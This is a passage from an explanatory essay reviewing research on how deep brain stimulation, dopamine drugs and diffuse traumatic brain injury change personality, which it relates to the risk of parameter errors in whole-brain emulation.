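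### Release, excitation, compulsion or a response to illness

Geschwind thought that abnormal excitation explained the personality changes in epilepsy. Between seizures, a diseased patch of temporal lobe keeps producing brief electrical discharges called spikes. Over time, these might make the brain's emotional regions more reactive, so that ordinary events come to feel momentous. Geschwind doubted that missing tissue was responsible, because patients often improve after surgeons remove the front of the temporal lobe, which leaves them with even less tissue. The recovery of KM, the violent patient whose temper improved after Penfield's operation, is consistent with this reasoning. But nobody had done a controlled study of the surgery, and drugs that stopped the seizures often did not change the personality.

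Release is a more natural explanation for the artists, because they are losing tissue. *Network changes associated with right anterior temporal lobe atrophy* examined 22 people with shrinkage mainly in the right temporal lobe. Didic and colleagues summarise the results as linking an intense focus on fixed interests, which for some was art, to stronger connections in a relatively healthy network. *Hypergraphia for Poetry in an Epileptic Patient* tentatively extends the idea to epilepsy, suggesting that an underactive right hemisphere might release writing and rhyming in the left.

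Compulsion is compatible with either mechanism. The term describes how people pursue the activity, and compulsion may explain why the same kind of disease leads one person to paint and another to play solitaire all day.

The change could also be an understandable response to events. Someone who feels the presence of God during a seizure might become religious because of it, and someone who loses a job has time to paint. *Interictal mood and personality disorders in temporal lobe epilepsy* (Perini, Tosin and colleagues, 1996) found psychiatric disorders in 80% of people with temporal lobe epilepsy, 22% of people with another form of epilepsy and 10% of people with diabetes. Chronic illness alone therefore poorly explains their psychiatric problems, though the study was not about new interests. In some cases, the change also came too early to be a reaction to other symptoms. Four of Friedberg's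 artists started before their other symptoms appeared, and a patient in *Gastaut-Geschwind Syndrome, Faciobrachial Dystonic Seizure, and Autoimmune Limbic Encephalitis*, whose immune system was attacking the brain, developed hypergraphia and a religious fixation before the seizures began.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by following patients from an early stage with repeated scans and electrical recordings. If release is responsible, activity in the spared region should rise before the new interest appears, and it should rise less in patients who have the same damage but no new interest. If spikes are responsible, the interest should fade when they stop, even if surgery has removed more brain tissue. If the interest is only a reaction to illness, such interests should be about as common in people with equally serious diseases that don't affect the brain.

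Release is the most worrying of these mechanisms for emulation, because it would not require any missing neurons. If builders made the inhibitory connections from one region to another slightly too weak, the second region might become overactive in an otherwise accurate copy. They could test for this by strengthening the connections, rerunning the same day, and checking whether the copy still wanted to paint.

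## Can an electrode or a drug alter character?

If a patient's character changes during deep brain stimulation (DBS), doctors can adjust or stop the stimulation to see whether the old character returns. They cannot do this test after a stroke because they cannot restore the lost neurons. In DBS, surgeons place thin electrodes deep in the brain, and a stimulator in the chest sends electrical pulses through them. With a remote control, a doctor can change the voltage, send the current through a different part of the electrode, or turn the device off.

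Patients treated with electrodes or drugs resemble an emulation with a wrongly set parameter more closely than stroke patients do. Such an emulation would have all its neurons, but some would fire too easily or signal too weakly. Inserting an electrode does a little damage, but nearly all the neurons survive, and the pulses change how they fire. Drugs destroy no tissue. They act wherever the brain has the right receptors, as an error in simulated chemistry would.

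If someone's behaviour repeatedly changes when the current is switched on and changes back when it is switched off, the current is very probably the cause. Among the lesion patients, the schoolteacher whose tumour grew back came closest to meeting this standard. Stimulation is still an imperfect model of an error in an emulation, because a stimulator imposes its own rhythm on the tissue, often at more than a hundred pulses a second, whereas a wrong parameter would distort the activity that the neurons produce themselves.

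### A small target

Most of the evidence comes from people with Parkinson's disease. Surgeons treating them often target the subthalamic nucleus, a lens-shaped cluster of neurons about a centimetre long, deep in each hemisphere.

Anatomists usually divide the nucleus into three parts. The motor part, towards the top and outside, helps control movement and is the surgeons' target. The limbic part, towards the bottom and inside, is involved in emotion and motivation, and the associative part is involved in thinking and planning. According to *Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*, tracing studies in macaques found connections between the nucleus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the orbitofrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate. These are among the regions where damage alters character. The borders between the parts are uncertain, and *Contribution of the subthalamic nucleus to motor, cognitive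 and limbic processes* (Bertrand, Chabardes and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole division as still debated.

A common type of electrode has four metal contacts near its tip, each 1.5 millimetres long and half a millimetre from the next. Switching from one contact to its neighbour therefore moves the centre of the current by two millimetres. The current spreads into the surrounding tissue, and reaches further at higher settings. *Anatomical Correlates of Uncontrollable Laughter With Unilateral Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes two patients whose electrodes were lower, further forward and closer to the midline than the surgeons had planned. Both began to laugh uncontrollably when doctors turned on the lowest contacts.

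### Two millimetres and a change of mood

In 2007 Luc Mallet and colleagues tested different parts of the nucleus separately in two patients. As Benarroch (2008) recounts, stimulation through a contact in the front inner part consistently produced hypomania, a milder form of mania in which people are typically elated, talkative and incautious. Brain scans taken during the tests showed changes in activity in both the limbic and the associative areas of the cortex.

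Ulla, Thobois and colleagues, in *Contact dependent reproducible hypomania induced by deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, studied five patients who became hypomanic with some electrode contacts and not with others. Their average score on a mania scale was 7.8 with the contacts that caused hypomania and 0.6 with the others. Nine of the ten contacts that caused hypomania were in the substantia nigra, just below the subthalamic nucleus. The two studies disagree about the exact spot, but in both, the same person could be elated or calm depending on which contact was on.

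Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, filmed the change in a man of 73. He was normally calm and had no psychiatric history. After an earlier adjustment, he had grabbed a waitress in a restaurant, and he described himself as "doing things he wanted to do but also did not want to do". The team then changed his settings one at a time:

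| Setting | Mood score (lower is happier) | Excitement (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 51 | 2–3 |
| Right lower contact raised to 3.5 volts | 43 | 3–4 |
| Left lower contact added at 2.5 volts | −4 | 5 |
| Right lower contact reduced to 2.8 volts | −3 | 4 |
| Usual settings again | 46 | 3 |

He felt ecstatic as soon as the left contact came on. He paced about, squatted in a corner, grabbed an examiner by the leg and swung his arms as if he were conducting an orchestra. He became relatively calm again at his usual settings.

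The electrode's position doesn't fully explain his reaction. In a computer model of the current, the stimulation covered about as much of the limbic and associative parts on the right as on the left, yet stimulating the right side hardly affected his mood. He may also have been susceptible, because a higher dose of his Parkinson's drugs had once made him hypersexual and given him hallucinations.

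Stimulation can disturb mood in other ways. *Stimulation dependent induction of fear and depression in deep brain stimulation* describes a 58-year-old man who had shown no sign of anxiety before surgery but felt severe fear caused by the stimulation. *Clinical MRI to predict motor and non-motor effects of deep brain stimulation* links worsening apathy to a different set of sites, though in a fairly small group of patients.

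### How often it happens, and whether it goes away

Coutinho and colleagues put the rate of elevated mood after surgery on this nucleus at roughly 4–15%. *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson’s Disease* reviewed the records of 82 patients and found elevated mood in nine (11%), but the episodes rarely met the formal criteria for mania or hypomania.

The best estimate comes from *Mania induced by STN-DBS* (Prange, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a study that followed 111 consecutive patients for a year. Eighteen (16%) developed mania, all but one of them men. In 15 of the 18, the current was reaching the limbic part of the nucleus. The mania resolved after doctors moved the current to the motor part, and a year after surgery these patients could move as well as the others. The doctors had often also reduced the patients' dopamine drugs or given them an antipsychotic, so moving the current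 may not fully explain the recovery.

Switching off the current does not always help. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a patient who was still manic after six weeks without stimulation. His mood had changed after the operation in a way that he and his family liked, and it became a clinical problem only when doctors turned on another contact nine months later. Perhaps the stimulation had altered connections in his brain or started a self-sustaining process. If the same thing happened in an emulation, correcting the faulty setting might not be enough, and the builders might have to restore a copy saved before the fault took effect.

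### Choosing too quickly

A loss of self-control is a change of character, unlike a cheerful mood alone. Michael Frank and colleagues tested one kind of self-control in 2007. They suspected that when a choice is difficult, the subthalamic nucleus briefly holds back every possible response, giving the person time to think. Stimulation might interfere with this pause.

In the experiment described in *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, participants chose between symbols that brought a reward with different probabilities. Some choices were easy because one symbol was clearly better. Others were hard because both were good, such as when one paid off 80% of the time and the other 70%. Healthy older people slowed down for the hard choices, as did Parkinson's patients who had not had surgery, whether or not they had taken their medication, and patients with electrodes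 when the current was off. With the current on, patients chose faster when the choice was hard than when it was easy.

This is good evidence that stimulation caused the haste, because the operated patients slowed down normally without it. But the patients had little to lose by hastily picking the 70% symbol. Later results are mixed. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* reviews four studies of difficult choices, with 65 patients in total, and only two of the studies found that stimulation made patients more impulsive.

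Other kinds of self-control seem unaffected. Seinstra, Wojtecki and colleagues (2016), in *No Effect of Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation on Intertemporal Decision-Making*, tested 40 patients and found that stimulation did not make them less willing to wait for a reward. *In Parkinson’s disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation* (2024) reported on 20 patients tested on and off both medication and stimulation. Together, the two treatments made patients worse at holding back a movement, but neither affected how much evidence they gathered before deciding or how they valued delayed rewards.

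These studies mostly used the contact that was best for the patient's movement, so they may underestimate the effects of a badly placed current. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* reports experiments from Valerie Voon's laboratory in which stimulation through the lower contacts made Parkinson's patients more inclined to take risks.

### Two patients who changed with the current

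*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man who had received brain electrodes three years earlier for advanced Parkinson's disease. He had become manic, with chaotic behaviour, delusions of grandeur and serious debts. A mood-stabilising drug did not help. When doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgment returned but he could no longer get out of bed, and they found no setting that preserved both his judgment and his ability to move.

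He could live in a nursing home, mentally well and severely disabled, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. When the current was off, his doctors considered him competent to decide, and he chose the current and the ward. Discussing the case later in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) add that the range between too little current and too much had narrowed as his disease advanced. The effect of a setting therefore depended on the state of his brain. He presumably chose the current for the mobility and accepted the mania that came with it, so his choice doesn't show that he preferred his manic self.

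The other patient changed in a much more agreeable way. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) call him Mr. B in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation*. He had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) for 46 years when surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region involved in reward. Over the next six months, his score on a standard OCD scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt so confident that he called himself "Mr. B. II".

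He had never cared much about music, though he liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch songs. About half a year after surgery he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. From then on he listened almost only to Johnny Cash, bought all the CDs and DVDs, and never tired of them. When the stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

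Mantione and colleagues considered whether this was a new compulsion, but he enjoyed the music and felt no distress if he couldn't listen. They also suggest that Cash's songs suited his new confidence, which would make the change in taste a by-product of his recovery. Nobody switched the current on and off in a controlled test, and he may have felt worse in several ways when the battery was flat. Musical taste also isn't part of character in the sense used here. Still, the preference was lasting and quite specific, and it disappeared when the current stopped and returned when it resumed.

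### Does stimulation usually change personality?

In 2018 Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued that the general claim that deep brain stimulation changes people's personalities rested on poor evidence. A reply, *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, emphasizes how hard the question is to study in Parkinson's disease. The disease damages regions involved in emotion, motivation, inhibition and judgment, so a patient's personality may change without any electrode.

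Questionnaire studies have not settled whether deep brain stimulation changes personality. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review of the instruments researchers use, describes an early study in which Houeto and colleagues used the Iowa scales and found that personality traits had improved in 35% of patients and worsened in another 35%. A later study by the same group found no change in traits. *Psychiatric Symptoms in Parkinson’s Disease Patients* reports on 14 people assessed before surgery and a year later. Impulsivity scores had risen by 9% and anxiety scores had fallen by 29%, but the study had no comparison group, and the rise in impulsivity was only just statistically significant.

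At least four things could change a patient after surgery, and the current is only one of them.

Patients often need only 50–65% of their previous medication dose once stimulation begins. The lower dose may be why some patients stop gambling, and it may also leave patients short of dopamine, which could explain a loss of drive. Long-term prospective studies have found that impulse control disorders often improve after surgery, according to *Decisional impulsivity and the associative-limbic subthalamic nucleus in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, although a few patients develop new ones.

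Researchers interviewed patients and family carers for *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*. A few said the patient had become selfish, irritable or impulsive. In some cases the trait had appeared earlier in the illness and then grew stronger. One carer said her relative now cried at films, which he had never done. Some changes faded within months and others stayed.

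**Relief from disability.** A person who can suddenly walk and dress without help may argue more with the spouse who used to care for them. People may also find it strange to depend on a machine in their brain. *Losing Meaning* mentions patients who felt "like a robot".

*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025), a small study, allows a rough comparison between 17 people with electrodes and 15 who received levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, from a pump connected to the gut. Eleven of the 17 with electrodes (65%) thought they had become less conscientious, as did ten of the 15 with pumps (67%). Since people without electrodes reported the change about as often, the current is probably not the main reason for it. However, everyone was judging from memory, and the people with electrodes had typically had them for four years, while half of those with pumps had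 used them for six months or less.

In OCD, however, the treatment is supposed to change how patients think and feel, and *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that what looks like a new personality may be part of the recovery. Someone who no longer spends hours seeking reassurance may finally be able to act on long-held wishes.

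Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen seem to be right about the average patient. The evidence that stimulation typically changes personality is weak, and much of it can't separate the effects of the current from those of everything else that changes after surgery. The evidence is much better for a minority of patients, whose mood and restraint changed when a doctor altered a stimulator setting while the disease and the drugs stayed the same.

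### Dopamine drugs and compulsive behaviour

Dopamine agonists are drugs that mimic dopamine at its receptors. They ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, but they also stimulate the brain's reward pathways, as Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira (2026) note in *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson’s disease*. Some people who take them develop impulse control disorders, in which they gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

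The DOMINION study, a large North American survey published in 2010, linked impulse control disorders to dopamine agonists, and later studies found the same link. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, examined 470 patients in Luxembourg. Of those who took an agonist, 15.4% had signs of a disorder, compared with 6.9% of those who did not. The disorders became more common among the agonist users the team followed for two years.

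*Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders* reports that, in Spain, 12.7% of 613 patients with Parkinson's had these disorders, compared with 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. The risk increased with the dose of dopamine agonist. Patients who developed a disorder were also more likely to have had an impulsive personality or similar problems before, so the drug may have strengthened an existing tendency in some of them.

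Estimates of how common impulse control disorders are depend heavily on who is asked and how. Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease patients*, interviewed 217 patients in Shanghai and found disorders in 4%. A Brazilian study, *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder*, used a screening questionnaire and found symptoms in 42 of 90 patients (47%), most often binge eating. A questionnaire may count mild overeating that a specialist would not call a disorder.

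Parkinson's disease might make people more vulnerable to impulse control problems, but it doesn't seem to be necessary for them. Beccuti, Guaraldi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased prevalence of impulse control disorder symptoms in endocrine diseases*, found more of these symptoms in people who took dopamine agonists for hormonal conditions. Stopping the drug seems to help. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, most of the behaviours were more common in people taking an agonist than in people who had stopped. The survey did not follow individuals as they stopped, so it is weaker evidence than switching an electrode on and off in the same person. Reducing or stopping the agonist is still the usual treatment, although it can cause withdrawal symptoms and make movement worse (*Impulse control and related behavioral disorders (ICRD) in Idiopathic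 Parkinson's Disease*).

An emulation whose dopamine receptors were all slightly too sensitive might resemble these patients. But most people who take dopamine agonists do not become compulsive gamblers, so the same error might severely alter one person's emulation and leave another's almost unchanged.

### Drugs and the price of hurting someone

*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) tested concern for others by measuring how much money healthy volunteers would give up to avoid hurting a stranger, and whether a drug changed the amount. In one experiment, 89 people took either a placebo or a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin. In the other, 86 people took either a placebo or levodopa.

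Each volunteer made 172 choices between less money with fewer electric shocks and more money with more shocks. The shocks were mildly painful and would go to the volunteer in some trials and to an anonymous stranger in others, but the volunteer always kept the money. At the end, a computer picked one choice and carried it out.

The team fitted a model to the choices. Leaving out a term for people's extra dislike of losses, the value of accepting Δ*m* more money and Δ*s* more shocks is:

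Δ*V* = (1 − κ)Δ*m* − κΔ*s*

κ (kappa) measures a person's aversion to harm. Each volunteer has one κ for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to the stranger. If κ is 0, the person will accept any number of shocks for a profit. The person is indifferent when the two terms are equal, so the price of one shock is κ/(1 − κ). Raising κ from 0.3 to 0.4 increases that price by more than half, from about 0.43 to 0.67 in the model's units.

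On the placebo, volunteers demanded an average of 35p for each shock to themselves and 44p for each shock to the stranger. Citalopram raised these amounts to 60p and 73p. The effect was larger in volunteers who received more of the drug for their body weight. Two years earlier, Siegel and Crockett (2013) had proposed in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* that serotonin makes people value other people's outcomes more. But citalopram increased aversion to harming oneself about as much, so it may have made people more cautious about pain in general rather than kinder.

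Levodopa had a weaker effect. It did not significantly change either κ, but it reduced the difference between them, so that people no longer clearly put the stranger first. They gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the whole experiment than people on the placebo did. This result was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and the two drugs did not differ significantly in this respect, so citalopram may affect the difference too.

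Neither drug altered people's pain thresholds, and changes in mood did not explain the results. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people normally spare a stranger partly because they can't be sure how much the shock will hurt. Levodopa may make them feel more certain. Consistent with this, people usually took longer to decide for the stranger than for themselves, and levodopa reduced the delay. If that explanation is right, volunteers on levodopa may have cared about the stranger as much as before but worried less about misjudging the pain.

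## What does damage scattered through the brain do to personality?

A lesion or an electrode mainly affects one part of the brain, but a car crash or a bad fall can cause small injuries to nerve fibres in many parts at once, which doctors call diffuse axonal injury. An emulation might have similarly scattered faults if its builders had traced thousands of connections wrongly. Most of the research on personality covers traumatic brain injury in general, meaning any brain damage from an outside force, so it includes many people with bruised frontal lobes as well as damaged fibres.

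### How a fibre breaks

Neurons send signals along long fibres called axons, and white matter consists largely of bundles of these fibres. According to *Why Most Traumatic Brain Injuries are Not Caused by Linear Acceleration*, acceleration in a straight line mainly changes the pressure inside the brain, while rotation makes neighbouring layers of tissue slide past each other. This sliding, called shear, stretches the axons. By one estimate, neurons begin to malfunction when the tissue stretches by about 20%.

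An axon can spring back from a gentle stretch, but a sudden pull makes it brittle. *Biomechanics of Traumatic Head and Neck Injuries on Women* describes how the pull disrupts the microtubules, thin tubes inside the axon that act as tracks for materials travelling along it. These materials pile up at the damaged spot, the axon swells, and over the following hours or days it may break there, leaving the neuron unable to signal across the gap. *Diffuse axonal injury in brain trauma* explains that pathologists find the swellings by staining for a protein that collects in them when transport fails.

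The damage is scattered unevenly. Ubukata, Tanemura and colleagues (2015) say in *Cognitive Impairments in Patients with Diffuse Axonal Injury* that it mostly affects the white matter near the midline, the corpus callosum and the upper brainstem.

Ordinary CT and MRI scans show bleeding and bruises, but single broken axons are far too small to see. Diffusion imaging detects them indirectly by measuring how water moves. Water moves more easily along a healthy bundle of axons than across it, and damage reduces this difference. *Mapping Traumatic Axonal Injury Using Diffusion Tensor Imaging* compared 68 patients, typically scanned about a year after injury, with 36 healthy people. It found clear abnormalities even in some patients whose ordinary MRI scans were normal. Patients who had recovered less well tended to have more abnormal white matter.

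### How often personality changes

The best overall figures come from the 2026 review *Personality change after traumatic brain injury*, which pooled 17 studies of adults. About 68% of patients had a personality change, counting almost anything that relatives or clinicians called one. This estimate is fragile, falling to 43% when the reviewers corrected for small studies that may have gone unpublished and rising to 74% when they removed one outlying study. Just under 30% of patients received a formal diagnosis of personality disorder, and that estimate was much more robust.

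Brooks, Campsie and colleagues, in *The five year outcome of severe blunt head injury*, interviewed close relatives of 42 patients in Glasgow one year and five years after the injury. The relatives reported these problems, among others:

| Problem | At 1 year | At 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Personality change | 60% | 74% |
| Slowness | 65% | 67% |
| Poor memory | 67% | 67% |
| Irritability | 67% | 64% |
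| Threats of violence | 15% | 54% |

The patients may really have become more threatening. But the share of relatives who felt under heavy strain also rose from 24% to 56%, and exhausted relatives may describe a patient less kindly than they did four years earlier. Some other patients improved. The 2026 review describes a study of 40 people in which the rate of personality change fell from 80% after two and a half years to 60% after 10 to 15 years.

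### Which traits change

"Personality change" in this literature usually means trouble with temper and mood. The reviewers counted the signs that studies included under the term. Irritability or frustration appeared in 21 studies, depression in 17, mood swings in 17 and loss of empathy in only three. This suggests that patients typically become short-tempered rather than callous after a head injury, although researchers may not have asked about empathy very often.

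Questionnaires designed for the general population show smaller changes. They usually measure neuroticism (a tendency to feel negative emotions), extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Kurtz, Putnam and Stone had relatives rate patients soon after the injury and again six months later, and only extraversion fell significantly.

A better design is to measure people before they are injured, which is possible when they already belong to a long-running survey. *Evidence of Big-Five personality changes following acquired brain injury* (2016) used such a survey from Australia. It compared 114 people who had brain injuries from accidents or other causes with 1,321 similar people from the general population. Extraversion and conscientiousness fell more in the brain-injured group. It then compared the same 114 people with 746 who had other disabling conditions,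 and only the difference in conscientiousness remained. People who can't work or go out much may become less sociable even without brain damage, but a drop in conscientiousness is harder to explain that way.

Neither study reported a significant fall in agreeableness, the trait of the five that is closest to concern for others. This doesn't quite contradict the relatives in Glasgow, because the average can stay the same while individuals change a great deal, if some become meeker and others more quarrelsome. But it's unlikely, given these results, that head injuries change most people's characters in the same direction.

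### Other explanations

People who have serious accidents are not a random sample of the population. Thirteen of the 42 Glasgow patients had been in trouble with the law since their injuries, for offences ranging from breach of the peace to attempted murder, and eight of the 13 had also been in trouble before. Brooks and colleagues therefore do not attribute the offences to the injuries.

Pain, shock and lost work can also change people. In *Personality change following head injury* (1997), 68 patients with head injuries and 28 with injuries to other parts of the body described themselves as they were before the accident and six months after it. Both groups reported changes in neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness, with no difference between the groups. This result is the hardest to explain if brain damage is responsible for the changes. But the comparison group was small, and the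 patients were judging themselves, partly from memory.

*Psychiatric Disorders After Pediatric Traumatic Brain Injury*, however, found new psychiatric disorders within three months in 32 of 65 children with brain injuries (49%), but in only 7 of 53 children with orthopaedic injuries such as broken bones (13%). Pre-existing problems and family circumstances did not explain the gap. Researchers also followed 47 men for five years and found that anxiety and depression rose and then declined while anger persisted, so low mood was probably not the only cause of the anger.

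Some patients have a financial reason to feign a personality change. *Forensic psychiatric analysis of organic personality disorders after craniocerebral injury in Shanghai* reports that assessors see many feigned cases, and that the diagnosis still depends largely on the person's history and how they present themselves.

### Mild injuries

These explanations matter most after mild injuries, where the damage is hardest to show. About 90% of traumatic brain injuries are mild to moderate, according to *Altered White Matter Integrity after Mild to Moderate Traumatic Brain Injury*, and most people's symptoms disappear within three months. CT scans are usually normal.

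If someone is still irritable a year after the injury, it is difficult to say why. *The relationship between personality traits and health-related quality of life* used a standard questionnaire on symptoms after concussion. Scores on it correlated so strongly with measures of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress (0.6–0.7) that the paper left those measures out of its analysis. A high score may therefore reflect distress as much as damaged fibres. In the Shanghai study, people with a personality disorder after a moderate or severe injury scored lower on conscientiousness than injured people without one. Low conscientiousness is the one trait that seems specific to brain injury, but the difference was not significant after mild injuries.

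*Elevated Aggression and Reduced White Matter Integrity in Mild Traumatic Brain Injury* (Dailey, Smith and colleagues, 2018) linked aggression to damaged white matter, but the study had only ten patients and 16 healthy controls. Lasting personality changes probably do occur after a single mild injury, but nobody has good evidence of how often.

### Children

*Predictors of Personality Change Due to Traumatic Brain Injury in Children* (Max, Levin and colleagues, 2006) followed 177 children aged 5 to 14 who had been hospitalized with mild to severe brain injuries. Interviewers closely supervised by child psychiatrists or psychologists questioned both parents and children, and counted only changes from how the child had been before the injury. In the first six months, 22% of the children they could reassess had a personality change. The rate was 13% in the next six months and 12% in the second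 year. Personality change is more common after severe injuries. In an earlier study of 37 severely injured children, 38% had a persistent change and another 22% had a temporary one.

Nearly all the affected children had unstable moods. Some also became aggressive or disinhibited, but apathy was rare. Throughout the study, more severe injuries made a personality change more likely. In the second year, a change was also more likely in children who had weaker social skills before the injury. Those with a change had averaged 87 on a scale of these earlier skills, compared with 98 for the others. Perhaps a child who has learned to get along with people can relearn it more easily.

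Only 99 of the 177 children came back for the final assessment, partly because the funding ran out, so the 12% amounts to 12 children.

### Does ability survive?

EVR, the accountant with ventromedial damage, kept an IQ well above average while his life fell apart. The children with personality changes were very different. Max, Wilde and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Change Due to Traumatic Brain Injury in Children and Adolescents*, tested children from the same group six months after injury and compared the 26 who still had a personality change with the rest. The differences below are in Cohen's *d*, where 0.8 is conventionally large:

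| Ability | How much worse the changed children did (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Full-scale IQ | 1.14 |
| Processing speed | 0.89 |
| Verbal working memory | 0.73 |
| Planning | 0.68 |
| Verbal memory | 0.66 |
| Divided attention | 0.54 |
| Stopping a movement | 0.17 |

A difference of 1.14 would be about 17 IQ points if the children's scores varied as much as those of children in general. The changed children had worse injuries, which explains part of the gap, but all the differences except the last remained significant after Max and colleagues adjusted for injury severity, family background and earlier attention problems. In the last row, children who could not control their tempers were about as good as the others at stopping themselves from pressing a button, so not every kind of self-control had suffered.

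Adults with diffuse damage also lose ability. Ubukata and colleagues tested ten men in Kyoto who had almost no visible bruising, so their injuries were about as close to pure fibre damage as patients' injuries get. Their average IQ was about 80, but their IQ before the injury was unknown. They did worst on processing speed, scoring more than two standard deviations below normal, which would put them in the slowest 2–3% of people. They were also somewhat worse than healthy men at judging feelings from photographs of people's eyes (54% correct, compared with 63%). A companion paper, *Corpus Callosum Pathology as a Potential Surrogate Marker of Cognitive Impairment*, linked slower thinking with damage to the corpus callosum. Neither study measured the men's conduct.

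Some evidence hints that conduct can change out of proportion to ability. In Glasgow, relatives were under greater strain at five years when the patient's behaviour was more disturbed, but not when the patient had more memory problems. If memory and conduct had always deteriorated together, both should have predicted the strain. Many relatives also said the memory problems had little effect on everyday life.

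Spikman, Milders and colleagues (2013), in *Deficits in Facial Emotion Recognition Indicate Behavioral Changes and Impaired Self-Awareness*, asked partners, relatives and friends about 51 patients with moderate to severe injuries. People close to the patients reported far more behavioural problems than people close to healthy controls did (*d* = 1.14). Patients who were worse at recognising sad faces had more problems, but this test accounted for only about 22% of the variation in the ratings (a correlation of −0.47). In earlier work by the same group, recognising emotions was more sensitive to brain injury than any general cognitive test they used. However, doctors had referred these patients to look for behavioural problems, so they were probably more disturbed than most.

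None of these studies identifies a group of people with diffuse damage whose character changed while their mental speed and attention stayed normal. Some individuals may fit that description, but severe scattered damage usually harms both character and ability. An emulation with comparable damage would be slow and inattentive, and its builders would notice. This favours the all-or-nothing argument, at least for scattered faults of that severity.

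### Damaged fibres or bruised frontal lobes?

A closed head injury often bruises the ventromedial and orbitofrontal cortex, because of the shape of the skull beneath them. A tumour or stroke in these same regions can alter character. If a patient has both bruises and broken fibres, the bruises alone might explain a change in personality.

The study of 177 children is one of the few that compared the two. In the second half of the first year after injury, personality change was more common in children with damage to the superior frontal gyrus, a strip of cortex along the top of the frontal lobe, even after allowing for the severity of the injury (*p* < 0.004). Damage to the orbital cortex was also linked to personality change, but the link was not significant once the researchers allowed for whether a child had any lesion. In the second year, only damage to the frontal white matter predicted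 personality change (*p* < 0.02). Max, Levin and colleagues suggest that other regions can take over from a damaged patch of cortex, but only if the connections between them still work. The idea is sensible, but several children with both superior frontal damage and a personality change missed the later assessment, and the study used ordinary MRI, which would have missed much of the fibre damage.

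In adults, the evidence that the location of damage matters is strongest for apathy. *A Biopsychosocial Framework for Apathy Following Moderate to Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* describes a comparison in which people with ventromedial damage were more apathetic, according to those who knew them, than people with damage elsewhere. The damage seemed to cause apathy by impairing their judgment of what things were worth to them. Another study found that apathy was associated with damage to the left frontal lobe, the insula and the anterior cingulate, but also with damage to white matter, including the corpus callosum. Both studies involved penetrating wounds, which are a poor guide to the effects of rotational injury.

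The best positive study of fibres is *Abnormal neurite density and orientation dispersion in frontal lobe*, which compared 44 young adults with old brain injuries to 45 controls. It linked impulsive and hyperactive behaviour to abnormal fine structure in the frontal lobe. None of the 44 had attention or hyperactivity problems before the injury, so it is less likely that they were already impulsive and that this led to their accidents.

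If broken fibres were the main cause, patients with more severe injuries should change more. Doctors often judge severity by how long a patient goes without forming continuous memories after the accident. *Personality and behavioural change after severe blunt head injury*, an earlier report on the Glasgow patients, found that this measure did not predict how much personality changed in the first year. In the later report, it correlated modestly with disturbed behaviour, at 0.38 after one year and 0.32 after five, though the five-year correlation was not significant. It therefore accounted for roughly 10–14% of the variation in disturbed behaviour. All these patients had severe injuries, which makes any effect of severity harder to detect, and the length of memory loss is only a rough guide to the number of broken fibres.

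The location of visible damage doesn't predict personality change well either. One study of 28 patients in the 2026 review found similar changes in personality scores wherever the damage was. Kinnunen, who compared 40 patients with 40 healthy people, found that the location and amount of visible damage predicted *cognitive* problems poorly, probably because ordinary scans miss much of the fibre damage. The same could be true of personality, but Kinnunen's result doesn't show that.

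There is no good evidence that fibre damage predicts personality change better than frontal bruising does. Most of the positive results involve frontal damage, either to fibres or from bruising. To separate the effects of the two, researchers would need to give the same adults diffusion scans, map their bruises, and ask people who knew them before the accident how they had changed.

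## Why does damage in some places change character and in others not?

Scattered damage to the brain's fibres tends to harm character and ability together, but a lesion in one place can be much more selective. Someone who loses part of the visual cortex may go partly blind and otherwise remain the same person. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can change someone's character enough to ruin their marriage while leaving their sight and IQ intact.

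The obvious explanation is that different regions do different jobs. Neuroscientists have also proposed an explanation based on wiring. Some regions are hubs, with unusually many or unusually varied connections, and damage to a hub may disturb regions far away. If hubs explained character changes, the builders of an emulation could use the connectome to find the regions where errors risk changing character, without knowing what each region does.

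### Two kinds of hub

The simplest way to find hubs is to count connections. A region's degree is the number of other regions it has links with. But a busy airport may fly only to cities in its own country, and a region with a high degree may likewise have links only within its own network. The participation coefficient measures how widely a region's links reach across different networks:

*P* = 1 − Σ (*k*ₛ / *k*)²

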